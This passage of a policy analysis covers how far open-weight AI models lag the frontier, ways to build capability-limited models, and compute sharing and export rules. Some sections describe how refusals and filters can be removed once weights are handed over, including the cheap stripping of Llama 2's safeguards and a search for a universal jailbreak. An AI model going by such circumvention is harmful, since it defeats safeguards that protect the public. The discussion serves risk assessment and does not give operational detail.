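Adaptation is the benefit users notice most, especially speakers of languages that large companies neglect, but the evidence of its economic value is thin. Özcan and colleagues cite figures from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. The number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America also rose sharply, but GitHub linked this only indirectly to open AI tools. Studies that estimate larger benefits mostly measure open-source software in general.

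Releasing a model's weights also puts pressure on competitors to release theirs. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but decided to release weights after DeepSeek published R1 and became famous for it. A monopoly project would have no competitors, so it would not face this pressure.

Several proposals would keep these benefits for weaker models while withholding the strongest. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish an advanced model only after showing it is safe enough. The Chinese researcher Huang Li, cited by Cheung and Wang, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those that could help someone make biological weapons. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could download small models for teaching, researchers would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, on the provider's computers and with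 full records. Regulators would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would decide its tier. A moderately capable model that could act for long periods without supervision would therefore go in the most restricted tier.

All of these schemes would keep the most dangerous models from an excluded state, so the main question for that state is whether models move down the tiers as they age. The Chinese draft's ranking test would no longer restrict a model once ten better ones existed, though the model might still exceed the other limits. A monopoly project could adopt a simpler rule and publish each model two years after finishing it. If each year's version were worth 20 units more than the last, the state's copy would stay 40 units behind the newest version instead of falling further behind every year.

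The project could break that promise at any time, and the state's losses would then start to grow as in the earlier table. Waiting also adds less safety than it seems to, because a two-year-old model that could help someone make a pathogen when it was new still can, though it may look weak beside the newest one. The delay makes release safer only if vaccines, software repairs and other defences have caught up in the meantime.

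## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A state's fallback today is usually an open-weight model, so how much it would lose in a cutoff depends largely on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights are secret. Researchers usually measure this gap in time, by finding when a closed model first scored as well as today's best open model on the same tests. If that was four months ago, a state that lost access today would go back to roughly the AI that paying customers had then.

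This lag covers only how long open developers took to match past closed models. Nobody can measure how long they will take to match today's best closed model until an open developer has done it.

### The estimates

Individual tests stop being useful once most models pass them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines more than three dozen tests, or benchmarks, into a single scale. A model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

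In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months since the start of 2023, or about 7 points on the index. When it repeated the estimate for the first five months of 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points.

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found larger lags. In April 2026 it placed DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). GLM-5.2 came out in June and was probably the best open model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of about seven months for open models on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs.

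The Axios headline referred to Kimi K3, which came out in July and finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models while costing 40% less. But Anthropic already had a better model, Fable 5. *On Kimi K3* (thezvi) estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) found that by 3 December K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and an American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that refused to run Chinese models, or lost them because Beijing curbed their release, might have to fall back on a model nearly twice as far behind.

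Cyber ability matters to a state worried about its defences. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested models on a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the same attack later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats this second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Both gaps were smaller than most of those it had measured in 2025, which ran from six to ten months.

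Two other estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, in a study of 291 tasks, put the lag at about 5.7 months.

The lag is longer on tests that developers cannot see. In an informal comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train it on the answers. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern in software engineering. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public test, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 78% for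 GPT-5.5.

Private tests can also underrate open models, because evaluators often run them through outside hosting companies, whose settings may be faulty and lower the scores. Faulty settings are unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

The studies also disagree on whether the gap is closing. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that it had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while the British institute found that it had narrowed for cyber capabilities.

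### Four months or seven

Epoch AI's two figures for early 2026, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, seem inconsistent. Epoch reports that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a rise of 8 points takes nearly seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model that looked worse in 90% of them would still count as level. When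 Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

That leaves about a month, part of which probably arises because the best score stays flat until somebody releases a better model, and then jumps. Epoch's September 2026 scores make it possible to compare the two measures for particular models, using the stricter test of a higher score.

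| Open model and date | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag in time | Points behind the best closed model | Those points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months | 7.6 | 6.5 months |
| Kimi K2.6, 23 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.1 months | 10.7 | 9.2 months |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months | 10.5 | 9.0 months |
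| Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.2 | 4.4 months |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. Kimi K2.6's lag in time grew by only three days, but it fell another three points behind. Claude Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in cyber ability, and Epoch AI placed it about seven months ahead of the trend. If an open model had equalled the best closed one just before Mythos came out, a day after the release it would have been only a day behind in time but more than half a year's normal progress behind in ability.

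Epoch's scores also change as new results come in. In May they put Kimi K2.6 about 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September the gap was almost 11 points.

The gap in score is probably a better measure of what a state would lose in a cutoff than the lag in months, because the state would lose ability rather than time. That loss can grow even if the lag stays the same. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of almost 5.

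### What the lag leaves out

Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and the leading companies do not always release their best ones. These missing models matter more for the balance of power between the state and the project than for the cutoff loss, since a state cannot lose a model that nobody offered it. Suppose the project sells a model that is 8 points ahead of the fallback but keeps a second one that is 20 points ahead for its own use. The state would depend on the first, but the project might use the second against it in a dispute.

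The estimates also assume that the state can run the open model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips, and Kimi K3 needs even more memory. A country without such chips could rent them, and using an open model can be cheap. At the developers' own prices, one long run of the British network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But the hosting company could cut the country off too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier. For a state with only ordinary computers, that is a better estimate of how far its fallback would lag than four months.

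Average scores are a poor guide to reliability. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws. These results are preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed the testers to run only some of their evaluations. A defence agency that needed a model to complete long jobs unsupervised would still find the open-weight fallback much worse than a lag of a few months suggests.

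Other users might hardly notice the difference, because a model that is good enough for a job stays good enough even if a better one appears. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

### If the rivals stopped training

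Today's lag is short because rival companies keep training models and publishing the weights. Some may also be distilling their models from the closed ones they compete with. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. The Decoder also raised distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyberattacks than the leading American models. If open developers rely on distillation, part of the fallback's progress comes from the closed models it is supposed to replace.

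A monopoly that banned outside frontier training would stop most of this. Suppose the fallback is 8 points behind when the ban starts, and the project's model keeps improving by 14 points a year. If nobody improves the fallback, the gap after *t* years is 8 + 14*t* points. The last column of the table assumes outsiders can still add 5 points a year by refining old models.

| Years after the ban | Gap if the race had continued | Gap if the fallback is frozen | Gap if outsiders add 5 points a year |
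|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 22 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 36 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 | 50 | 35 |

A gap of 36 points is about the distance between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5. By that measure, a state cut off two years after the ban would face a drop about as large as going from Fable 5 back to GPT-4. The later rows are rougher estimates, because no single set of benchmarks compares models well across such different periods.

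The 5 points a year are only a guess, but the fallback is unlikely to stop improving completely. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from post-training. Outsiders could do the same with the last open models released before a ban, if the ban allowed post-training and they had enough chips. The gains would presumably shrink as they exhausted what an old base model could learn.

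The wording of the ban would also matter a lot. Forethought's limit for outsiders, 10<sup>27</sup> operations, is about a hundred times what Epoch estimates DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, its leading model of April 2026. Since outsiders could not count on buying the newest chips, a chip shortage would probably constrain the fallback before that limit did. A strict ban set at today's level would freeze the fallback much sooner.

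Nobody knows how fast a monopoly project would improve its own model. It might slow down without competitors, and at half the present pace the gap to a frozen fallback after two years would be 22 points instead of 36. It might also speed up if AI took over more of the research. Outsiders could keep learning from the best model's answers if the project sold access to it, but not if the project kept that model to itself.

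A wider gap would matter little for jobs that a frozen model already did well enough. The effect on cyber defence would depend largely on who else had the newer model. If the ban worked, criminals and other excluded states would be stuck with old models too, so the state's defenders would face attackers with similar tools. Only the project, its members, or anyone who had stolen the project's weights would badly outmatch them.

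## Narrow and capability-limited models

A monopoly project could improve other states' fallback without handing over its best model by giving them capability-limited models, which are built or restricted to lack certain dangerous abilities. A hospital might then own a model that reads scans well but can't help design a virus. How safe this is depends on how the developer imposed the limit, because some limits disappear once the recipient has the weights.

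### Four ways to limit a model

A developer can train a model for a single field. *GENERator* (2025) describes a model of DNA trained only on the genomes of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so its training data contained no viral genomes. A developer can also build a general model but remove dangerous material from its training data, train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. For example, the public web server for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, will not make predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*.

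| Method | Why the model doesn't help with dangerous requests | What happens when a state gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training for one field | It never learned about other fields | The limit lasts until someone trains the model on other material |
| Removing dangerous training data | It has gaps in its knowledge | The limit lasts until someone fills the gaps |
| Training to refuse | It has the ability but has learned to decline | A little further training removes the limit |
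| Filtering from outside | A separate program blocks the request or the answer | The state can run the model without the filter |

Refusals are fragile because the model still has the ability to do what it refuses to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the view that safety training often adds only a "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. That is why researchers could strip the safeguards from Llama 2 so cheaply.

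### Fable and Mythos

Filters work much better while the provider keeps the weights, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic lifted the cyber filters for the vetted partners that got Mythos 5, and planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber ones. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would switch off all the protections, and didn't find one, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

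Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a precaution and calls these its "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Because dangerous requests are rare, a wider margin blocks many harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it catches. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter stops 99% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. If a wider margin raised those rates to 99.9% and 20%, the filter would catch about one more dangerous request and block another 150,000 harmless ones. That could still be worthwhile if the one extra request might have led to an epidemic.

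Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a revised filter in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then explain laboratory results and help doctors with clinical work, but it still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that these restrictions left it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Useful and dangerous work overlap in these fields. For example, to develop the blood pressure drug captopril, scientists had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom.

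At launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any diversion, but that average reveals little about how the filters affect people who need the blocked subjects. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and the filter diverted all of theirs, 98% of sessions would still run normally. Likewise, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports nearly equal scores for the newest pair of models on a general test of scientific research, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The filters would barely affect a state that mainly wanted help with office work, but its virologists would have to apply for vetted access.

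This arrangement would fail if the weights were transferred. A government that received Fable 5's weights could leave out the filters and train away any refusals, so it would in effect have Mythos 5.

### Removing knowledge before training

A project that wanted to hand over weights would therefore need a limit inside the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training text could keep a model from learning material related to biological weapons. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered or unfiltered text. A program flagged documents that contained suspicious terms. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a later phase. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the documents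 flagged in the later phase and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, so a hospital could probably adapt a filtered model to its own records without accidentally weakening the limit.

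The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. A provider hosting the model could use this to open a library of sensitive material to trusted users only, but it loses that control once a state has the weights. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The harmless stand-in they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

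Later experiments suggest that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases about medicine instead of whole documents. They chose medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medicine than an unfiltered model that had received one 7,000th of the training. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one 30th.

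In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. At about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much medical text to undo the limit as with filtering alone, but that was still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the original training text. The model also got worse at biology, though less than at medicine. A project that removed dangerous biology might similarly damage the medical knowledge that excluded states want most.

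Training a separate model for each set of permissions would be expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoided this by adding small modules to a model and steering what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language into a separate module for each subject. Deleting a module removed most of the model's ability in that subject, about as effectively as filtering the training data, so one training run could replace five. A monopoly project could use this method to host the complete model for its members and give other states a copy without the dangerous modules. However, the attackers in these tests had only about half a million tokens of text for each subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what was removed.

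### Limits on biology models

Developers already release narrow biology models with deliberate gaps. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs (the letters of the genetic code) from all domains of life. Its developers left out viruses that can infect human cells, which made its predictions about human viruses worse (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026, *The time window before biological AI spreads*).

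Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that modest further training could restore some of the missing ability. Recovery was harder when the new data came from more distantly related viruses. Even without further training, the model's internal workings contained some relevant information, so its answers made the gap look more complete than it was.

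The best evidence on durability comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and barely changed their other performance. But further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost. That cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data.

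These results look worse than those of O'Brien and colleagues, probably in part because most of the relevant protein data is public. A gap in a model's knowledge offers less protection if anyone can download the missing material. The gap might last longer in a field where the material is secret or expensive to produce, but a government could often obtain it more easily than a lone criminal could.

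### Are narrow models useful and safe enough?

The argument for sharing narrow models is that excluded states mostly want help with particular tasks, and a model built for a task can do it about as well as a general one. If the model can do little harm and the provider can be trusted to decide what to leave out, states get most of the benefit at little risk.

Some evidence suggests that narrow models can be good enough. *GENERator* reports strong results in its field without extreme size or cost. Toh and Jain argue that a small model with limited abilities provides most of the value for teaching, with a fraction of the potential for misuse. That is plausible for schools, since explaining algebra doesn't require the best model available.

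Research is a harder case for narrow models. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes would affect a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy. It did better than dedicated protein models, without being trained specifically for the task. In another test it chose and ran protein-design tools without human help, and matched or beat skilled human operators. Anthropic was promoting its own product, but the second test points to a problem with sharing only narrow tools, which is that somebody has to choose the right tool, notice when it fails and try another. A country with few specialists would get less from the same tools than a country with many specialists or a general model to operate them.

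Narrow models for crop forecasts, translation and reading scans are harmless, but a model trained to find flaws in software can help an attacker as much as a defender. Toh and Jain would put tools for biological design under tighter control than general systems of similar ability. Maiwald and colleagues add that specialised biology models are usually small, which makes them easier to copy and alter. Leaving the dangerous part of a field out of a model can also remove what the recipient needs. For example, a public-health laboratory tracking an outbreak needs a model that works well on human viruses, but Evo 2's developers deliberately weakened its performance on them.

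The provider's judgement is the weakest part of the argument, because a provider has commercial and political reasons to call something dangerous. In June 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted an Anthropic statement that Fable 5 would become less effective when customers used it to develop competing models. Unlike the cyber and biology filters, this restriction gave users no notice. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company said it didn't want to speed up the developers most willing to break its terms. Even if that was sincere, the restriction also protected Anthropic's lead. Customers who got poor results could compare them with results from a rival's model, but under a monopoly there would be no equally good model.

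Outside review would help excluded states judge a project's claim that only a model with fewer abilities is safe to share. Trump and colleagues want developers of biological AI to name the ability that justifies each restriction and say what would end the restriction. They also propose early access for qualified institutions abroad, including scientists in regions likely to suffer from outbreaks. An excluded state could reasonably ask for both before accepting the project's claim.

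### A tool without the means to replace it

A state that owns a narrow model depends less on the project. The state in the earlier examples gets 100 units a year from access and would get 60 from its fallback. Suppose reading scans, forecasting harvests and translation account for 40 of the 100 units and 24 of the 60. If the project gives the state narrow models that provide 38 units in those areas instead of 24, the total fallback rises to 74 and the first-year loss from a cutoff falls from 50 to 36. Most of the remaining loss comes from general work and from the fields that the project considers too dangerous to share.

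How long the benefit lasts depends on the task. A model that reads scans accurately this year will still do so in five years if the hospital keeps similar machines. A cyber-defence model becomes outdated much faster, because attackers get better tools.

A state that receives only a narrow model's weights learns little about building the next model, as with any other weights. But narrow models are the kind a mid-sized state could most realistically learn to build. Rathi and Radford trained their largest model on only eight data-centre chips. If the project also supplied the code and the harmless data, the state's universities could retrain the scan reader when hospitals bought new machines, or build another for a disease the project had ignored.

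A project that shared narrow models would probably still build better ones. Working largely independently for over a week, Mythos 5 gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and used it to train a specialised model. According to Anthropic, this model outperformed a recent one published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. A state that received only the small model could run it on modest hardware, but would not have the general model that made it.

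## Compute allotments and shared public compute

A state that wants to retrain a narrow model, or to run an open-weight one after a cutoff, needs its own chips or time on someone else's. Compute can't be copied the way weights can, so a thief who breaks in gets some hours of computing rather than a file that can spread. But sharing compute comes closer than sharing anything else to letting a state build its own models, which is why some states want it and some donors hesitate.

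### Rented hours, a joint centre and chips at home

The simplest allotment is a number of hours on a foreign cloud. The provider owns and runs the machines, and the state's engineers load their data and run jobs remotely. A state could instead hold a share in a joint centre that several governments pay for and one hosts, or own chips in a data centre on its own soil.

| Form | What the operator can do | What the chip supplier can do | What a government with power over either can do |
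|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on a foreign cloud | Close the account in minutes | Refuse the operator more chips while it serves the state | Order either of them to stop |
| Share of a joint centre | Suspend a member's users, if the agreement allows it | Withhold new chips and spare parts | Shut the site, if it is the host; ban exports to it, if it is the supplier's government |
| Chips on home soil | Little, because the state runs them or has legal power over the company that does | Withhold new chips and spare parts | Ban further sales and penalise the owner |

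Suppose a state uses 5,000 chips. If it rents them and the provider cuts it off, it has none the next day. If it owns them and normally replaces a fifth each year, an embargo would leave it with 4,000 after one year and 3,000 after two. The remaining chips would be ageing, but the state would have time to look for another supplier.

Rented chips still have one advantage over metered access to a model: the state can keep what it trains on them. Training software regularly saves snapshots of the unfinished model. If the state has copied these home and the provider cuts it off partway through a run, it can continue training on other machines. Time spent running a model for hospitals gives the state nothing comparable to keep.

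### How many chips a training run takes

A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training keeps it 40% busy on average, then

Chip-hours = operations ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3,600)

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. That comes to about 4 million chip-hours, or 460 chips running for a year. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training GPT-5 would take about 46 million chip-hours, or 5,200 chips running for a year, roughly eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5.

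Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index. If the compute estimates are roughly right, matching an existing ability takes far less compute than reaching it first. That is encouraging for a latecomer with a modest allotment, though part of the difference may come from distillation, which a monopoly project could restrict.

These figures cover only the final training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and generating data, so a state given exactly 4 million chip-hours would have to succeed on its first attempt. It would then need more chips to run the model. The much larger Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would fill the memory of at least 35 H100s.

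### What public schemes hand out

Europe shares compute on a large scale through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the European Union and participating countries that has deployed twelve supercomputers. It also oversees 19 "AI Factories", which offer computing time and expert help, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) lists three sizes of access grant for industry, called Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale.

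| Allotment | Chip-hours | Compared with Kimi K2.5's final run | Compared with GPT-5's final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Largest Fast Lane grant | 50,000 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Largest Large Scale grant | 2.4 million | 60% | 5% |
| All the time on 25,000 chips for a year | 219 million | 54 runs | Nearly 5 runs |

The comparisons assume chips as fast as an H100. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer uses the older A100, which is about a third as fast, so the largest grant there would cover less than a fifth of Kimi K2.5's training run. A state negotiating an allotment should therefore ask for a specific number of operations, or at least specify the chip.

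Applicants for small grants wait two working days for Playground and four for Fast Lane, and their projects need only be technically feasible. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* limits Fast Lane grants to three months. Large Scale grants last up to a year, and evaluators also judge innovation and impact. According to Finland's LUMI centre, small AI companies and start-ups pay nothing, while other companies pay for what they use. Industrial AI can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time, according to Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics.

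Applicants must be based in an EU member state, another participating state or a country associated with certain EU programmes, such as the research programme Horizon 2020. Tunisia joined Horizon 2020 as an associated country, so a Tunisian company could apply, but a Kenyan or Nigerian one could not. Applicants from most African states are therefore ineligible, however good their proposals are.

Other governments share compute without owning most of the machines. India subsidises time on chips that private companies run. In 2024 the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, through which federal agencies and companies contribute computing time to American researchers. Both schemes serve mainly domestic users, as Europe's does. A monopoly project that wanted to help excluded states would have to give priority to foreign users instead.

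Europe's next centres will be much bigger. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids to build up to seven AI Gigafactories. It expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the centres to open within 18 months. Industrial consortia will run them, and the EU and national governments will buy computing time as anchor customers. Non-binding slides on the Polish government's website give a minimum of 25,000 H100-equivalent chips for a medium-sized centre at opening, and 100,000 for a large one at full size. The last row of the table shows what 25,000 chips could do if one user had the whole centre, but many customers will share it.

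None of the AI Factory grants for industry lasts longer than a year. That suits a start-up with one model to train, but not a health service that needs to use a model every day. The largest Fast Lane grant would run one copy of Kimi K3 on 35 chips for about two months. A state could count compute towards its fallback only if it had a standing entitlement or its own machines.

### The American rule of 19 November 2026

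Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad that they could not buy. American guidance from 2009 and 2014 treated the sale of computing time as outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On 19 November the Commerce Department narrowed that exception without Congress changing the law.

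The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute counts as significant at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's is about 16,000, so about 750 H100s would reach the threshold. By the earlier formula, 750 H100s could complete Kimi K2.5's final run in a little over seven months, but would need seven years to complete GPT-5's.

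A provider cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work over several sites, because linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips for local customers, even second-hand, and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Providers already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Commerce will decide each application individually, so some of these services may continue.

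Chip sellers went further than the rule required. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers told companies that rent out AI chips they would get no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers. Nvidia itself had allowed up to half. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips also came up for sale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. A supplier that fears losing its licence has good reason to cut off lawful customers as well.

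The damage also reached other customers. The rule added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce thought buyers there were too likely to pass them on. A Malaysian university could therefore lose its order because of what other buyers in Malaysia might do. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers customers had already ordered, and that banks paused related loans.

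Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new licence requirement for the five countries if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud provider can therefore install chips in Kuala Lumpur without the licence that a Malaysian ministry would need for the same chips. This gives the ministry a reason to rent compute, the form of access that others can withdraw most easily. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

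The rule cannot physically stop a chip that is already running, so a government with chips on its own territory could ignore the rule and keep computing, though it would lose future supplies. A state could likewise keep using weights in breach of a contract. A customer renting compute from a foreign company would not have that option. China has at least threatened countermeasures, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judges that China keeps considerable leverage. A state of fifty million people that supplied nothing the project needed would have much less leverage.

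### What engineers learn, and what else they can train

Engineers with compute learn the skills they would need to build a replacement for the project's model, because they have to collect and clean data, write training code, choose the size of the model and work out why a run has failed. Engineers with metered access learn instead to write good requests and build products around the answers.

Even a small compute grant gives a team realistic practice at building models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, so 50,000 chip-hours would be enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model, about the size O'Brien and colleagues used, on 1.7 trillion tokens. The model would be far behind the frontier, but the team would have gone through most of the steps of building one and could repeat them on a larger scale if it got more chips.

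The argument that access to compute builds skill rests more on this reasoning than on measured results. EuroHPC provides onboarding and expert support along with compute hours, which suggests that hours alone are not enough. The best engineers a state trains this way might also emigrate, since the monopoly project would probably offer the best-paid jobs in the field.

The same hours can be used for dangerous training, because a chip does the same arithmetic whether the text is about crop disease or nerve agents. The experiment that stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 cost less than $200. At $2 per chip-hour, that is fewer than 100 chip-hours, or under 2% of a Playground grant. A state could also use its allotment to restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out of a model. Training a new model near the frontier takes millions of chip-hours and is much harder to hide.

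Compute alone does not supply a model or data. A small allotment would therefore add little risk if no dangerous open-weight model existed. Capable ones already circulate, but users can also rent small amounts of computing time commercially, so a grant of a few thousand hours probably still adds little to what a determined group could already do. The added risk is larger for grants of compute that only a government or a big company could otherwise afford.

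### Conditions and their limits

A cloud operator knows who its customer is, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also see how much data moves between the chips, and a job in which thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks is probably a training run. To learn what the model is for, the operator would have to inspect the code and data, but a health ministry would not want a foreign operator reading its patients' records. If the operator agrees not to inspect them, it may not be able to tell a small dangerous job from an ordinary one.

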